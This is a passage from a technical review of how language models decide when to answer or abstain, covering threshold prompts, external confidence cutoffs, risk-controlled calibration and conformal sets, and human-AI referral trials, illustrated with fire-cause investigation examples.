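Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how the test will score its answers. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns $t$ and a wrong answer earns 0. An answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ on average, so the model should answer only if $p > t$. This is Chow's rule with the threshold written into the prompt. An equivalent version gives nothing for abstaining and deducts $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, which is 1 point when $t$ is 0.5, 3 when $t$ is 0.75 and 9 when $t$ is 0.9.

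A model that always abstains scores exactly $t$. The gain or loss from answering some of the questions is

$$\text{coverage} \times (\text{share of answers that are right} - t)$$

so a model scores above $t$ only if more than a share $t$ of its answers are right.

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tried the rule on four frontier models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more often as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored less than they would have by abstaining on every question. This means that more than a quarter of each model's answers were wrong at 0.75, and more than a tenth at 0.9.

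The models did better at a threshold of 0.5. The score in this table is the share of questions answered correctly minus the share answered wrongly, so always abstaining would score zero:

| | No rule stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, with consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

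For the consistency check, the model answered each question twice and then judged whether the two answers agreed. If they didn't, the system abstained. The check improved every model's score at every threshold, so the models' own decisions about when to abstain could be improved.

### The wording of the prompt and the value of the threshold

A model that abstains more after reading the rule may be applying the threshold or just reacting to the mention of abstaining. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated these possibilities using 12 checkpoints (saved versions) of small open models. The checkpoints came from three stages in the training of OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, which have between 3 and 8 billion parameters.

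Moon gave them 500 short factual questions, with and without the rule of Kalai and colleagues, and varied the threshold. In half of the conditions, the prompt also contained a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain". The table shows the average share of questions on which the checkpoints abstained:

| | No rule | $t$ = 0.5 | $t$ = 0.75 | $t$ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
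| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, adding the line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should increase abstention, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it.

A rate of 93% can rise by at most 7 points, so the flat second row is weak evidence by itself. But Moon also tested four other models that abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line in place, and the higher threshold raised their abstention rates by at most 3.4 points. Other changes of wording had larger effects. At a threshold of 0.75, two paraphrases of the same rule led to abstention rates of 35% and 10%, while a line that allowed the model to say "I don't know" without mentioning a threshold led to 55%.

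Moon also checked whether each model's decisions were consistent with one another. If a model's probability for an answer stays the same, it can't abstain at a threshold of 0.5 and then give the answer at 0.9. Without the "I abstain" line, the average checkpoint made inconsistent decisions of this kind on 13.5% of questions, and the worst did so on 40%. (The stated threshold might itself have changed the model's probabilities, which the experiment could not rule out.)

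With the line, the models' decisions were nearly always consistent and resembled those of a model that gives almost every answer a probability below 0.5. For example, the final version of OLMo 3 abstained on 483 of the 500 questions at that threshold. When forced to answer those 483, it got 32% right, so it had withheld about 155 right answers. The line made the models cautious, but no number in the prompt controlled how cautious they were.

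### Decisions when the probability is given

A model might ignore the threshold because it has no usable estimate of its chance of being right. To test this, Moon wrote a prompt that showed the model its own answer, stated the probability that this answer was correct, gave the scoring rule and asked whether to answer or abstain. For example, if the stated probability is 0.8, the model should answer when the threshold is 0.5 and abstain when it is 0.9.

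Moon measured how much more likely the models were to answer at the lower threshold when the right decision depended on the threshold, compared with when it was the same at both. A model that follows the rule perfectly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. A model whose decisions shift gradually around the right thresholds might score 0.22. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037.

When Moon removed the question and answer and posed the choice in the abstract, the average rose to 0.18, and the Tulu 3 checkpoints scored between 0.30 and 0.51, so the earlier result does not show that the models can't compare two numbers. When the question and answer were included, the choices of Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 depended about as much on the model's own confidence in the answer as on the stated probability, so for these models the test did not isolate the use of the threshold.

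Two larger models, each with 14 billion parameters, did much better on this test. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 scored 0.31. But when they had to decide whether to withhold their own answers without being given a probability, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points, respectively. Testing that a model can apply a threshold to a stated probability therefore doesn't show that it will apply one to its own conclusions.

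### A threshold outside the model

The alternative is to make the model answer every time and have a separate program release or withhold the answer. Moon did this by asking each model, in a fresh conversation, whether its proposed answer was true or false, and reading the probability it gave to "true". These probabilities were badly calibrated, so Moon corrected them by measuring how often the model had been right at each level of confidence on questions with known answers. The program released an answer only if the corrected probability was above the threshold.

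This table compares the external threshold with the "I abstain" line on the same 500 questions, averaged over the 12 checkpoints. The gain is the score minus what always abstaining would earn:

| Threshold | Coverage: line / external | Answers that were right: line / external | Gain: line / external |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% / 46% | 82% / 71% | +0.025 / +0.092 |
| 0.75 | 9% / 17% | 84% / 82% | +0.008 / +0.012 |
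| 0.9 | 8% / 4% | 81% / 89% | −0.005 / +0.001 |

With the external threshold, coverage must fall as the threshold rises, because the same program applies every threshold to the same probabilities. The external threshold's advantage in score is clear at 0.5, could be chance at 0.75 and is tiny at 0.9. Moon found no clear sign that it was better at selecting correct answers, so its higher score at 0.5 probably came from releasing far more answers.

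The correction also depended on the kind of question. Half the questions came from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, which includes questions about obscure subjects. When Moon fitted the correction on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA at a threshold of 0.75, the program answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than always abstaining and 0.071 below the "I abstain" line. When the correction was fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, it made the program too cautious, but the program still beat the line at a threshold of 0.5. Presumably answers with the same raw confidence are right less often on PopQA, so a correction learned from TriviaQA leaves the probabilities too high.

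If a correction learned on one set of trivia questions can fail on another, an analyst should not expect it to work for fires. Fitting the correction also requires a fair number of questions with known answers. For the final version of OLMo 3 at a threshold of 0.75, the external threshold did worse than always abstaining when Moon fitted it on 100 questions, but better when he used 200. A fire service with 20 solved cases has far too few to fit the correction.

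Moon also fine-tuned OLMo 3 on examples with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The trained model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, which was not in its training data, although a lower threshold calls for more answers. After training on four thresholds, the model answered more questions at 0.3 than at 0.5. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt made both versions answer over 90% of questions at a threshold of 0.75. These results apply to one training method and mainly one model. The same method worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which scored better than always abstaining at 0.75 after training on 0.5 and 0.9.

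### Larger models and other studies

The frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the threshold rose, while Moon's small models did not. The difference in question sets probably doesn't explain this, because when Moon gave the final versions of the four small models 200 questions from a revised version of SimpleQA, none abstained detectably more at a threshold of 0.9 than at 0.75. But the frontier models differ from the small ones in both training and size, and the comparison doesn't show which of these matters.

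Moon summarises three other studies from 2026, with mixed results. Kumaran and colleagues found that large models abstained more when the prompt stated a higher threshold, but did not follow the threshold accurately. At a threshold of 10%, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions, though it should have abstained only when its chance of being right was below 10%. RiskEval, by Wang and colleagues, varied the penalty for a wrong answer and found that abstention hardly changed. Models scored better when the researchers applied a threshold to the models' stated confidence. In I-CALM, Zong and colleagues found that models responded much more to a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for errors.

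The I-CALM result seems to conflict with Moon's, because $t$ is itself a reward for abstaining and raising it had almost no effect. Moon suggests that models respond much more to whether there is a reward than to its size. That would explain both results, but it would also mean that a manager who raises the threshold in a prompt from 0.80 to 0.95 may see no effect.

Among open models, size alone does not make abstention follow the stated threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, OLMo 2 with 32 billion parameters scored higher under the stated rule than it would have by always abstaining, which none of the 12 small checkpoints did. Yet it abstained on 40% of questions at a threshold of 0.5 and 37% at 0.9. It scored well because its answers were usually right, and the stated threshold contributed little.

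### Missing answers and missing details

To test a plausibility floor, researchers have to give the model a list that lacks the right answer. In a 2025 study in JAMA Network Open, Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option in medical exam questions with a version of "none of the above". The models did worse on the altered questions. A model with a working floor would reject the remaining diagnoses because none fits the patient, while one that picks whichever option looks most familiar would choose a wrong diagnosis.

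The test is easier than real work in one respect, because the prompt suggests that the list may be incomplete. Moon's results indicate how much a named option can change a model's behaviour. An analyst who asks a model to rank arson, an electrical fault and self-heating, with no other option, should expect it to withhold an answer less often than it would in such a test.

It also matters how often a model chooses "none of the above" when the right answer is on the list. Suppose a model chooses it for 60% of fires whose true cause is missing and 25% of fires whose true cause is listed. If one list in ten lacks the true cause, only 21% of the model's "none of the above" answers are correct. A test that removed the right answer from every question would not measure these errors, and a model that always answered "none of the above" would get full marks.

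Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, removed evidence instead of the right answer. Their benchmark, MedAbstain, uses questions from US medical licensing exams and a private set of clinical questions. Each question comes in four versions:

- the original
- the original with an added option to abstain
- the original with key details removed
- a version with details removed and an option to abstain

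GPT-4.1-mini selected the details to remove. Without them, two or more diagnoses may fit about equally well, so the test resembles a near tie more than a bad lot.

Machcha and colleagues measured a model's uncertainty by how many options its shortlist needed to contain the right answer about 90% of the time. Adding an option to abstain generally lengthened this shortlist much more than removing key details from the question did. That comparison is not quite fair, because the abstain option is itself one more candidate for the shortlist. Uncertainty and abstention usually rose most when the question lacked key details and included an option to abstain, so the models responded somewhat to the missing evidence. Some models, such as GPT-4.1, did not always become more uncertain when they could abstain.

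Using a larger model, giving worked examples and asking for step-by-step reasoning all helped little. The easiest precaution for an analyst is therefore to include "undetermined" among the permitted answers. Ranking the causes with and without an important item of evidence, as suggested earlier for a doubtful alarm log, also shows whether that item affects if the model names a cause or withholds an answer.

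### Many hypotheses that fit the same observations

A list can also contain too many good explanations. In *GEAR*, He, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked nine language models to produce as many different hypotheses as they could for 1,500 small puzzles. Each puzzle gave one to four observations, and each hypothesis was a short program that had to reproduce them. In one of the paper's examples, the inputs 1, 10 and 100 all give the output 1. The rule might be to reverse the digits, divide the number by itself, or always return 1.

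The models produced 50,340 hypotheses, of which 17,835 fitted all the given observations. That is about 12 per puzzle across the nine models, though some were near-duplicates from different models. Another 28,159 contradicted at least one observation. This failure rate is high partly because each model continued with a puzzle until it had made three bad attempts.

He and colleagues then tested the surviving hypotheses on up to four further observations that the models had not seen. Many failed, but those that passed could still make different predictions. In one set of puzzles, the hypotheses that passed four of these tests gave an average of about 1.5 different predictions for each new input. The benchmarks the puzzles came from count only one hypothesis as correct, and He and colleagues estimate that this marks around 80% of equally plausible hypotheses as wrong.

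He and colleagues did not ask the models to rank the hypotheses, so the study does not measure how often the scores would be close. But if fit counts for most of the score, near ties should be common whenever there is little evidence and someone has looked hard for alternatives.

The same study suggests breaking such ties by testing an input for which the rules give different results. The input 20 separates digit reversal, which gives 2, from the other two rules, which give 1. Those two differ only on the input 0, because 0 divided by itself is undefined. Finding evidence that would separate two explanations of a fire is harder than running a program, because a model or a person has to work out what to expect if the fire was arson, and may get it wrong.

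### The commit-abstain margin

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked inside models for the point at which they decide to answer. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a raw score, called a logit, before it writes anything. Nguyen and colleagues divided the tokens into those that begin an abstention, such as the first token of "Don't know", and all the rest, which they treated as beginning an answer. Their commit-abstain margin is

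$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{abstain}}$$

where $z_{\text{answer}}$ is the highest logit among the answering tokens and $z_{\text{abstain}}$ is the highest among the abstaining ones. The model leans towards answering if the margin is zero or more. In one example, the margin was 3.25 on a question that has no answer, which makes the leading answering token about 26 times as probable as the leading abstaining one.

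The commit-abstain margin compares the top answer with "unsure" rather than with rival answers, so it is not a separation margin, despite its name. Suppose the logits are 5.0 for arson, 4.9 for an electrical fault and 2.0 for "unsure". The commit-abstain margin is 3.0, although the two causes are almost tied. If the logit for an electrical fault fell to 1.0, arson would have a clear lead, but the commit-abstain margin would still be 3.0.

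Across ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the sign of the margin matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases. If we pick one answerable and one unanswerable question at random, the answerable one has the higher margin about 81% of the time. Yet on average, 27% of unanswerable questions had a margin of zero or more, ranging from 11% for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 to 41% for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

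Nguyen and colleagues traced the margin to typically about 5% of the components they examined in each model. Components in the earlier layers push towards answering, and later ones push back towards abstaining, often too weakly to reverse the decision. A small separate classifier that reads the activity of these components chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the margin did. It also reduced unnecessary abstentions by a factor of 2.5. So some of the information needed for a better decision is present inside the model but does not reach the output.

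This may help explain Moon's results. Including the words "I abstain" in the prompt could directly raise the scores of the tokens that begin an abstention, while changing 0.5 to 0.9 elsewhere in the prompt would not raise them directly. Testing this would require measuring the margin under Moon's prompts.

### From factual questions to a single event

Asking a model when somebody was vice president mostly tests whether it can recall a fact. To explain a fire, the model has to weigh evidence in the prompt, some of which may be wrong. A model that is well calibrated about what it remembers could still be badly calibrated about what burn patterns imply, and the failed transfer between TriviaQA and PopQA is a reason to expect this.

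The factual questions give no list of rivals, so the experiments by Kalai and colleagues and by Moon do not test whether a model withholds judgement because its top two explanations are close. The scoring rule also treats all wrong answers alike. To reflect unequal losses, a prompt would need a separate limit on the probability of each rival, which is harder to follow than the single number that models already often fail to apply.

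One of Moon's checks does work for a single event, because it requires no known answer. The investigator can give the model the same file with thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. If the model withholds judgement at 0.5 but names arson at 0.9, its decision depends on something other than the threshold. If it names arson all three times, the result is ambiguous, because the model may give arson a probability above 0.9 or may be ignoring the threshold.

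## Thresholds and margins applied to a model's scores from outside

Moon's external program released an answer only if the model's corrected probability that it was true exceeded a threshold. Other external rules use other signals of confidence. All such rules need a signal that separates right answers from wrong ones, and most also need past cases to set the cutoff.

### Signals of confidence

If the analyst labels the explanations A, B and C, a program can read the raw score (logit) that the model gives each letter as its next token. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) turns these scores into probabilities with

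$$p(c)=\frac{\exp(z_c)}{\sum_{c'}\exp(z_{c'})}$$

where $z_c$ is the raw score of label $c$ and the sum covers only the labels on the list. Raw scores of 5.00, 4.96 and 2.92 for arson, an electrical fault and self-heating give probabilities of 0.48, 0.46 and 0.06. The paper's confidence signal is the gap between the top two, here 0.02, and its system passes the cases with the smallest gaps to a larger model. Because these probabilities sum to one, neither the top one nor the gap can serve as a plausibility floor.

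The difference between the top two raw scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so requiring a minimum difference sets a minimum ratio between those probabilities, or a ratio margin. According to *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers treat these scores as confidence signals because they predict correctness, although how a model arrives at its preference is largely unknown.

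Many commercial models show the user only text. An analyst can ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree, or ask the model for its confidence as a percentage. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) cites a 2023 comparison by Cole and colleagues, in which agreement across samples was generally a better basis for selecting answers than the model's probabilities, particularly for ambiguous questions.

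### Agreement across repeated answers

Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, tested agreement on two OpenAI models and two Anthropic models. They used 50 school mathematics problems, 50 multiple-choice questions and 30 instructions with a checkable constraint, such as writing a sentence without digits. Each model responded to each prompt five times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and they counted the majority response as its answer.

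| Five answers | Prompt-model pairs | Majority answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All agree | 421 | 40 (9.5%) |
| Some disagree | 99 | 61 (61.6%) |

Releasing only unanimous answers gave 81% coverage and cut the error rate from 19% to 9.5%. Also accepting four-to-one majorities raised coverage to 94% and the error rate to about 16%. These figures imply that a four-to-one majority was wrong about half the time, so an analyst should not read it as 80% confidence.

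The result is less impressive for questions that resemble a choice among explanations. On the multiple-choice questions, a wrong answer was more unstable than a right one in only about 66% of random pairings (counting ties as half), where chance would give 50%. Disagreement was an excellent sign of error on the constraint tasks, but there the "answer" was whether the reply obeyed the instruction, as checked by a program, and a user could have run the same check directly.

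The models made 30 of their 101 errors on the constraint tasks, and nearly all of those seem to have come with some disagreement between runs. If so, in about 40 of the other 71 errors, the models gave the same wrong answer in all five runs. So if five runs all blame the owner for the warehouse fire, they may all be making the same mistake.

### The order of the options

Reordering the explanations in a prompt can reveal a weakness that repeated runs of the same prompt miss. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 versions of open models on 12 benchmarks. It rotated the options so that each appeared once in every position, and counted a question as flipped if the model's choice changed. A model that always picks letter A flips on every question, because A holds a different option each time.

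Questions with a small gap between the top two options flipped more often. For a typical model and benchmark, a flipped question had a smaller gap than a stable one in 85% of random pairings. The pattern held even among questions that the model got wrong in every order. These results are good evidence for treating a small gap as a near tie, since something irrelevant to the question can reverse it.

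One way to correct for the order of the options is to ask the question twice, reversing the options the second time, and multiply each option's two probabilities. Suppose the model gives arson, an electrical fault and self-heating probabilities of 0.50, 0.44 and 0.06 in one order, and 0.41, 0.53 and 0.06 in the other. The products are 0.205, 0.233 and 0.004, and dividing each by their total gives 0.46, 0.53 and 0.01. The electrical fault now leads, but not by enough to endorse it.

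This method removed about a third of the flips. Dividing out the model's general preference for certain letters removed almost none. However, Ok and colleagues found that multiplying reduced flips partly by producing the same wrong option each time, so an answer that stays the same after reordering may still be wrong. *A novel method for analyzing output variations from large language model* (2026), a dataset and code for medical questions, includes a simpler rule that withholds the answer unless it is the same in every order.

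Larger models depend less on the order of the answer options. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the correct answer to every question first, then second, third and fourth. When models answered directly without examples, accuracy varied by 15.3 percentage points for the small Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. The share of questions affected is at least this large, because gains on some questions can cancel losses on others.

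Asking for step-by-step reasoning usually helped, but GPT-5.2's accuracy in Chinese still varied by 20.8 points with that prompt. Li and colleagues describe models that reason at length before answering as nearly immune, based on evidence from DeepSeek models. An analyst can check a single case by running it with the causes listed in every possible order, which takes six runs for three causes.

### A margin for each condition of a claim

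*Knowing When Not to Answer*, released in February 2026, describes a system that applies a threshold to how strongly the evidence supports or contradicts parts of a claim. It works in five steps:

1. A language model splits the claim into conditions, usually two to four, and marks those that the claim cannot do without as critical.
2. A separate model compares every condition with every sentence of evidence, and estimates the probability that the sentence supports the condition and the probability that it contradicts it.
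3. For condition $i$, the system keeps the highest support $s_i^{+}$ and the highest contradiction $s_i^{-}$, and calculates the margin $m_i=s_i^{+}-s_i^{-}$.
4. Fixed cutoffs label each condition supported, contradicted or missing evidence. One contradicted critical condition refutes the claim. A claim counts as supported only if all its critical conditions are, and any other result is "not enough information".
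5. The system releases the result if the largest absolute margin among the critical conditions, $\max_i |m_i|$, reaches the threshold $\tau$.

For yes-or-no questions, step 4 is looser, and the system answers "yes" if at least one critical condition is supported and none is contradicted.

The last step lets one decisive condition carry the whole score. Suppose the question is whether the owner burned the warehouse with petrol, the threshold is 0.80, and a condition counts as supported or contradicted at 0.60:

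| Critical condition | Support | Contradiction | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| There was petrol on the floor | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| The owner lit it | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.01 |

The system answers "yes" with a confidence of 0.95, although the evidence about the owner is evenly split. If it used the smallest margin instead, its confidence would be 0.01 and it would withhold the answer. The paper mentions this version but reports no test of it. Its reason for using the largest margin is that one clear contradiction should be enough to refute a claim. That is right for refutations, but an endorsement is only as strong as its least certain critical condition. A better rule would use the strongest contradiction when refuting and the weakest support when endorsing.

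The paper tested the system on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions with research abstracts as evidence, and SciFact, a set of scientific claims. The language models named below split the claims, and one separate model judged all the evidence. Each cell gives the error rate at coverages of 100%, 90% and 80%.

| Model | PubMedQA | SciFact |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-large | 44.0 / 45.1 / 46.3% | 60.5 / 55.1 / 49.6% |
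| GPT-4o-mini | 51.5 / 54.2 / 56.0% | 60.5 / 56.1 / 50.6% |
| DeepSeek | 56.0 / 57.5 / 59.0% | 60.0 / 56.1 / 50.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.0 / 63.3 / 61.9% | 60.0 / 55.6 / 50.6% |
| Mistral Large | 62.5 / 65.1 / 66.3% | 59.5 / 54.9 / 50.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0 / 67.5 / 65.6% | 60.5 / 55.9 / 50.6% |

On PubMedQA, withholding the least confident fifth of the answers raised the error rate for all six models, whereas withholding a fifth at random would have left it about the same. The paper reports that abstention often halves the error, but that would require much lower coverage.

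Splitting the questions into conditions also seems to have increased errors. When the system treated each PubMedQA question as a single condition, its error rate at full coverage was 45%, compared with 65% when GPT-5.2 split the questions and 62.5% when Mistral Large did. Earlier abstention, the paper's explanation for the better figures without splitting, cannot account for a difference at full coverage, where the system withholds nothing. More likely, each extra condition gave the judging model another chance to find a false contradiction. If it wrongly found a contradiction in 20% of conditions, a claim with three independent critical conditions would have a 49% chance of being falsely refuted.

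The SciFact error rates do fall as coverage falls, but the test could not show whether the system recognises a true claim. With the evidence check switched off, the system answered "not enough information" to every claim and scored 100%, which is possible only if every claim in the test carried that label. The test therefore measured how often the system wrongly supported or refuted a claim, which was about 60% of the time.

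### Setting a threshold to meet an error target

None of these signals comes with a natural cutoff. An analyst who wants at most 10% of released answers to be wrong could pick the loosest cutoff that met this target on past cases, but a cutoff can pass by luck. Wang, Duan and colleagues, in *COIN*, guard against this with an upper confidence bound:

1. Set aside cases with known answers that played no part in building the system.
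2. For a candidate threshold, count the $m$ cases it would release and the $w$ that are wrong.
3. Find the highest true error rate that could still plausibly produce so few errors.
4. Choose the loosest threshold for which this upper bound is within the target.

The bound in step 3, due to Clopper and Pearson, is the largest error rate $R$ that satisfies

$$P(\text{at most } w \text{ errors in } m \text{ cases} \mid R)\ \ge\ \delta$$

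where $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the bound is too low. With $\delta=0.05$, the bound holds with 95% confidence.

The table applies this to the invented record of 100 fires used earlier, and to a record ten times as large with the same proportions:

| Threshold | Wrong / released, 100 fires | Upper bound | Wrong / released, 1,000 fires | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2 / 40 | 14.9% | 20 / 400 | 7.2% |
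| 0.80 | 5 / 60 | 16.7% | 50 / 600 | 10.4% |
| 0.60 | 11 / 80 | 21.7% | 110 / 800 | 15.9% |

With a target error rate of 10%, an analyst who looks only at past errors would choose a threshold of 0.80, where 8.3% of findings were wrong. No threshold in the table passes the stricter test with 100 fires. With 1,000 fires, 0.90 passes and 0.80 narrowly fails, though 0.80 would pass if the target were 15%.

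Trying many thresholds makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. COIN's formula guards against this by requiring every stricter threshold to pass as well. Taken literally, this can never work, because the strictest threshold releases only one case, and even if that answer is right, the upper bound on the error rate is 95%. A practical alternative is to fix a short list of thresholds in advance, start with one strict enough to be safe but loose enough to release a fair number of cases, and stop loosening at the first failure.

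Wang and colleagues tested COIN on two sets of general questions, using five language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. With a target error rate of 15%, Qwen2.5-14B's released answers were wrong 14.2% of the time on the first set and 12.6% on the second. Setting the threshold with only a tenth of the cases lowered these rates to 13.1% and 10.2%, because a bound based on fewer cases is more conservative. On the first set, COIN released 85% of the right answers, compared with 49% for an earlier method.

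These targets were easy to meet. If Qwen2.5-14B had answered every question in the first set, it would have been wrong only 16.5% of the time, so meeting a 15% target meant removing very few errors. The results provide little evidence about a target of 1% or 2%, which is closer to what a finding of arson would need.

*Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention*, a worked example from the MAPIE software library, shows the drawback of the safety allowance. A judge model estimates the probability that each answer is a hallucination, meaning here that it contains something the source does not support. The program accepts the answer if this probability is below a lower cutoff, rejects it if the probability is above an upper one, and withholds judgement in between. One goal is for at least 80% of rejections to be correct.

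Choosing the cutoffs from past performance alone gave 0.40 for both, so the program never withheld judgement, and 81.6% of its rejections on new answers were right. With the confidence bound, the upper cutoff rose to 0.50. The program then withheld judgement on 7.7% of answers, and 88.0% of its rejections were right. Both versions met the target this time, but the first had little to spare. (The judge's scores were simulated, so the example illustrates the method without testing any real judge.)

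### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction, described earlier as a way to tell ambiguous cases from novel ones, can also produce a shortlist with a guarantee. Suppose a fire service has 99 solved fires and wants its shortlists to include the true cause 90% of the time. For each solved fire, the analyst records the probability the model gave the true cause, then finds the tenth-lowest of these 99 numbers. If that number is 0.30, the shortlist for a new fire contains every cause with a probability of at least 0.30.

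If the new fire is like the old ones, the probability the model assigns to its true cause is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The shortlist omits the true cause only if that probability falls in one of the ten lowest places, which happens 10% of the time. This guarantee doesn't require the model's probabilities to be calibrated, although poor ones make the shortlists longer.

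| Arson / electrical fault / self-heating | Shortlist |
|---|---|
| 0.85 / 0.10 / 0.05 | arson |
| 0.48 / 0.46 / 0.06 | arson, electrical fault |
| 0.62 / 0.32 / 0.06 | arson, electrical fault |

Two causes in the set count as a near tie because the evidence is too weak to exclude either at the chosen level, though one may still have a fairly large lead, as in the last row. The runner-up stays in the set because true causes have scored as low as 0.32 often enough in the past. The method therefore bases the margin on past cases, whereas a fixed margin of 0.20 would have let the analyst endorse arson.

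The highest-scoring of three causes always scores at least 0.33, so this shortlist is never empty. Unlike the p-values described earlier, it therefore cannot show that the true cause is not among the three.

The 90% guarantee applies to all the sets together, so it may not hold for single-member sets if those are the only ones endorsed. Suppose 1,000 fires produce 600 sets with one member and 400 with two, and 100 sets omit the true cause. If all 100 omissions are among the single-member sets, 17% of the endorsements are wrong. COIN's target applies to the released answers, which makes it better suited to a report that must name one cause. Wang and colleagues also criticize prediction sets for typically containing wrong answers, but a set that includes both causes in a near tie must contain a wrong answer, since at most one of them is right. Trials with people are needed to find out whether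 such sets improve their decisions.

### What the guarantees assume

COIN's guarantee requires the old and new cases to be independent draws from the same population. Conformal prediction makes a slightly weaker assumption, that the new case was equally likely to appear at any position among the old ones. A change in the kind of case can violate both assumptions, much as Moon's correction failed when he moved it from one set of trivia questions to another. A fire service that sets a threshold on house fires has no guarantee that it will work for warehouse fires. Even a good threshold can stop working when the service changes its model, its prompt or the way it writes up evidence.

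The promised error rate is also an average over cases. Suppose the system releases 100 findings and 10 are wrong, which meets a target of 10%. If 90 findings are electrical faults with 4 errors and 10 are arson with 6 errors, most of the owners accused of arson are innocent. A separate threshold for arson would help only if there were enough solved cases to set it.

An unprecedented event, such as the first fire in a new type of battery store, has no clear set of comparable past cases. An analyst might group it with warehouse fires, chemical fires or battery fires. Each group could give a different threshold and error rate, and statistics provide no basis for choosing between them. The analyst can still repeat the question and reorder the causes, because these checks require no past answers. If the leading cause changes, the analyst has a reason to withhold judgement. If it stays the same,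 the model may still be giving the same wrong answer each time, and there is no record from which to estimate how likely that is.

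## Trials of people working with systems that abstain or refer

When a system withholds an answer, a person usually has to decide. An error target such as COIN's covers only the answers the system releases, so meeting it doesn't show that the final decisions improve. Whether they improve depends on how well people handle the remaining cases and on what they see when they take over.

### The error rate of the whole team

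Let $\phi$ be coverage and $R$ selective risk, as before, and let $h$ be the error rate of the people who decide the referred cases. The error rate of the model and the people together is

$$\phi R+(1-\phi)h$$

In the invented record of 100 fires, with a threshold of 0.80, the model decides 60 fires and gets 5 wrong. Investigators decide the other 40, and the model's leading cause was wrong in 16 of those.

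| Who decides | Model's selective risk | Investigators' errors in 40 fires | Team's errors in 100 fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| model alone, no threshold | 21% | – | 21 |
| model and good investigators | 8% | 8 | 13 |
| model and average investigators | 8% | 16 | 21 |
| model and poor investigators | 8% | 20 | 25 |

With the average investigators, the threshold cuts selective risk from 21% to 8%, but the team makes the same number of mistakes as the model would have made alone, because the model makes 16 fewer and the investigators make 16.

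Referral reduces errors only if the investigators are wrong in fewer than 16 of the 40 fires, an error rate below 40%. Their usual error rate is 15%, but the referred fires are harder than usual. The same comparison applies to each further increase in the threshold. Raising it to 0.90 refers another 20 fires. The model was wrong in 3 of these, so the investigators would have to be wrong in at most 2 to reduce errors further.

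### What to tell the person who takes over

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, showed that people's accuracy depends on what they know about the referral. Records of how well an organisation's staff did before they had a model can therefore give a misleading estimate of $h$.

The researchers used photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. A model classified each photograph by whether it contained an animal, and deferred on about 1% of them. They showed each of 198 people 80 of the deferred photographs. Some screens showed a notice that the model had deferred, some showed the model's answer, some showed both and some showed neither.

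| Participants' accuracy | Model's answer hidden | Model's answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| No notice of deferral | 58.4% | about 56% |
| Notice of deferral | 61.9% | about 59% |

(The figures in the last column follow from averages in the paper.)

The notice helped, perhaps because people looked harder at photographs they expected to be difficult. Showing the model's answer did harm. Without the notice, seeing the answer raised people's accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when it was right and lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points when it was wrong. At those rates, showing the answer improves accuracy overall only if it is right more than about 63% of the time.

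The researchers chose the photographs for the experiment so that the model was right on half of them. It was right on 57.7% of all the photographs it deferred on. Showing its answers on that full set would still have lowered accuracy, but by less than one percentage point.

People and the model also tended to fail on the same photographs. When participants could not see the model's answer, they were right on 66% of the photographs that the model got right and on only about 50% of those it got wrong, which is no better than guessing. In the true mix of deferred photographs, they would have been right about 60% of the time, hardly better than the model. Because the model was right on 97.8% of the photographs it kept, even perfect human answers on the 1% it deferred could have raised the team's accuracy only from 97.4% to 97.8%.

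Bondi and colleagues don't expect the same pattern with other data or other users. Still, anyone who refers a fire to an investigator could easily copy the better arrangement by mentioning that the model withheld judgement and leaving out its prediction.

### Effects on the user's own judgement

Withholding an answer can also change what people do with later ones. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions. One group received advice every time, while the other saw "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. Both groups received advice on the last two, and the researchers recorded how often people switched to the recommended option.

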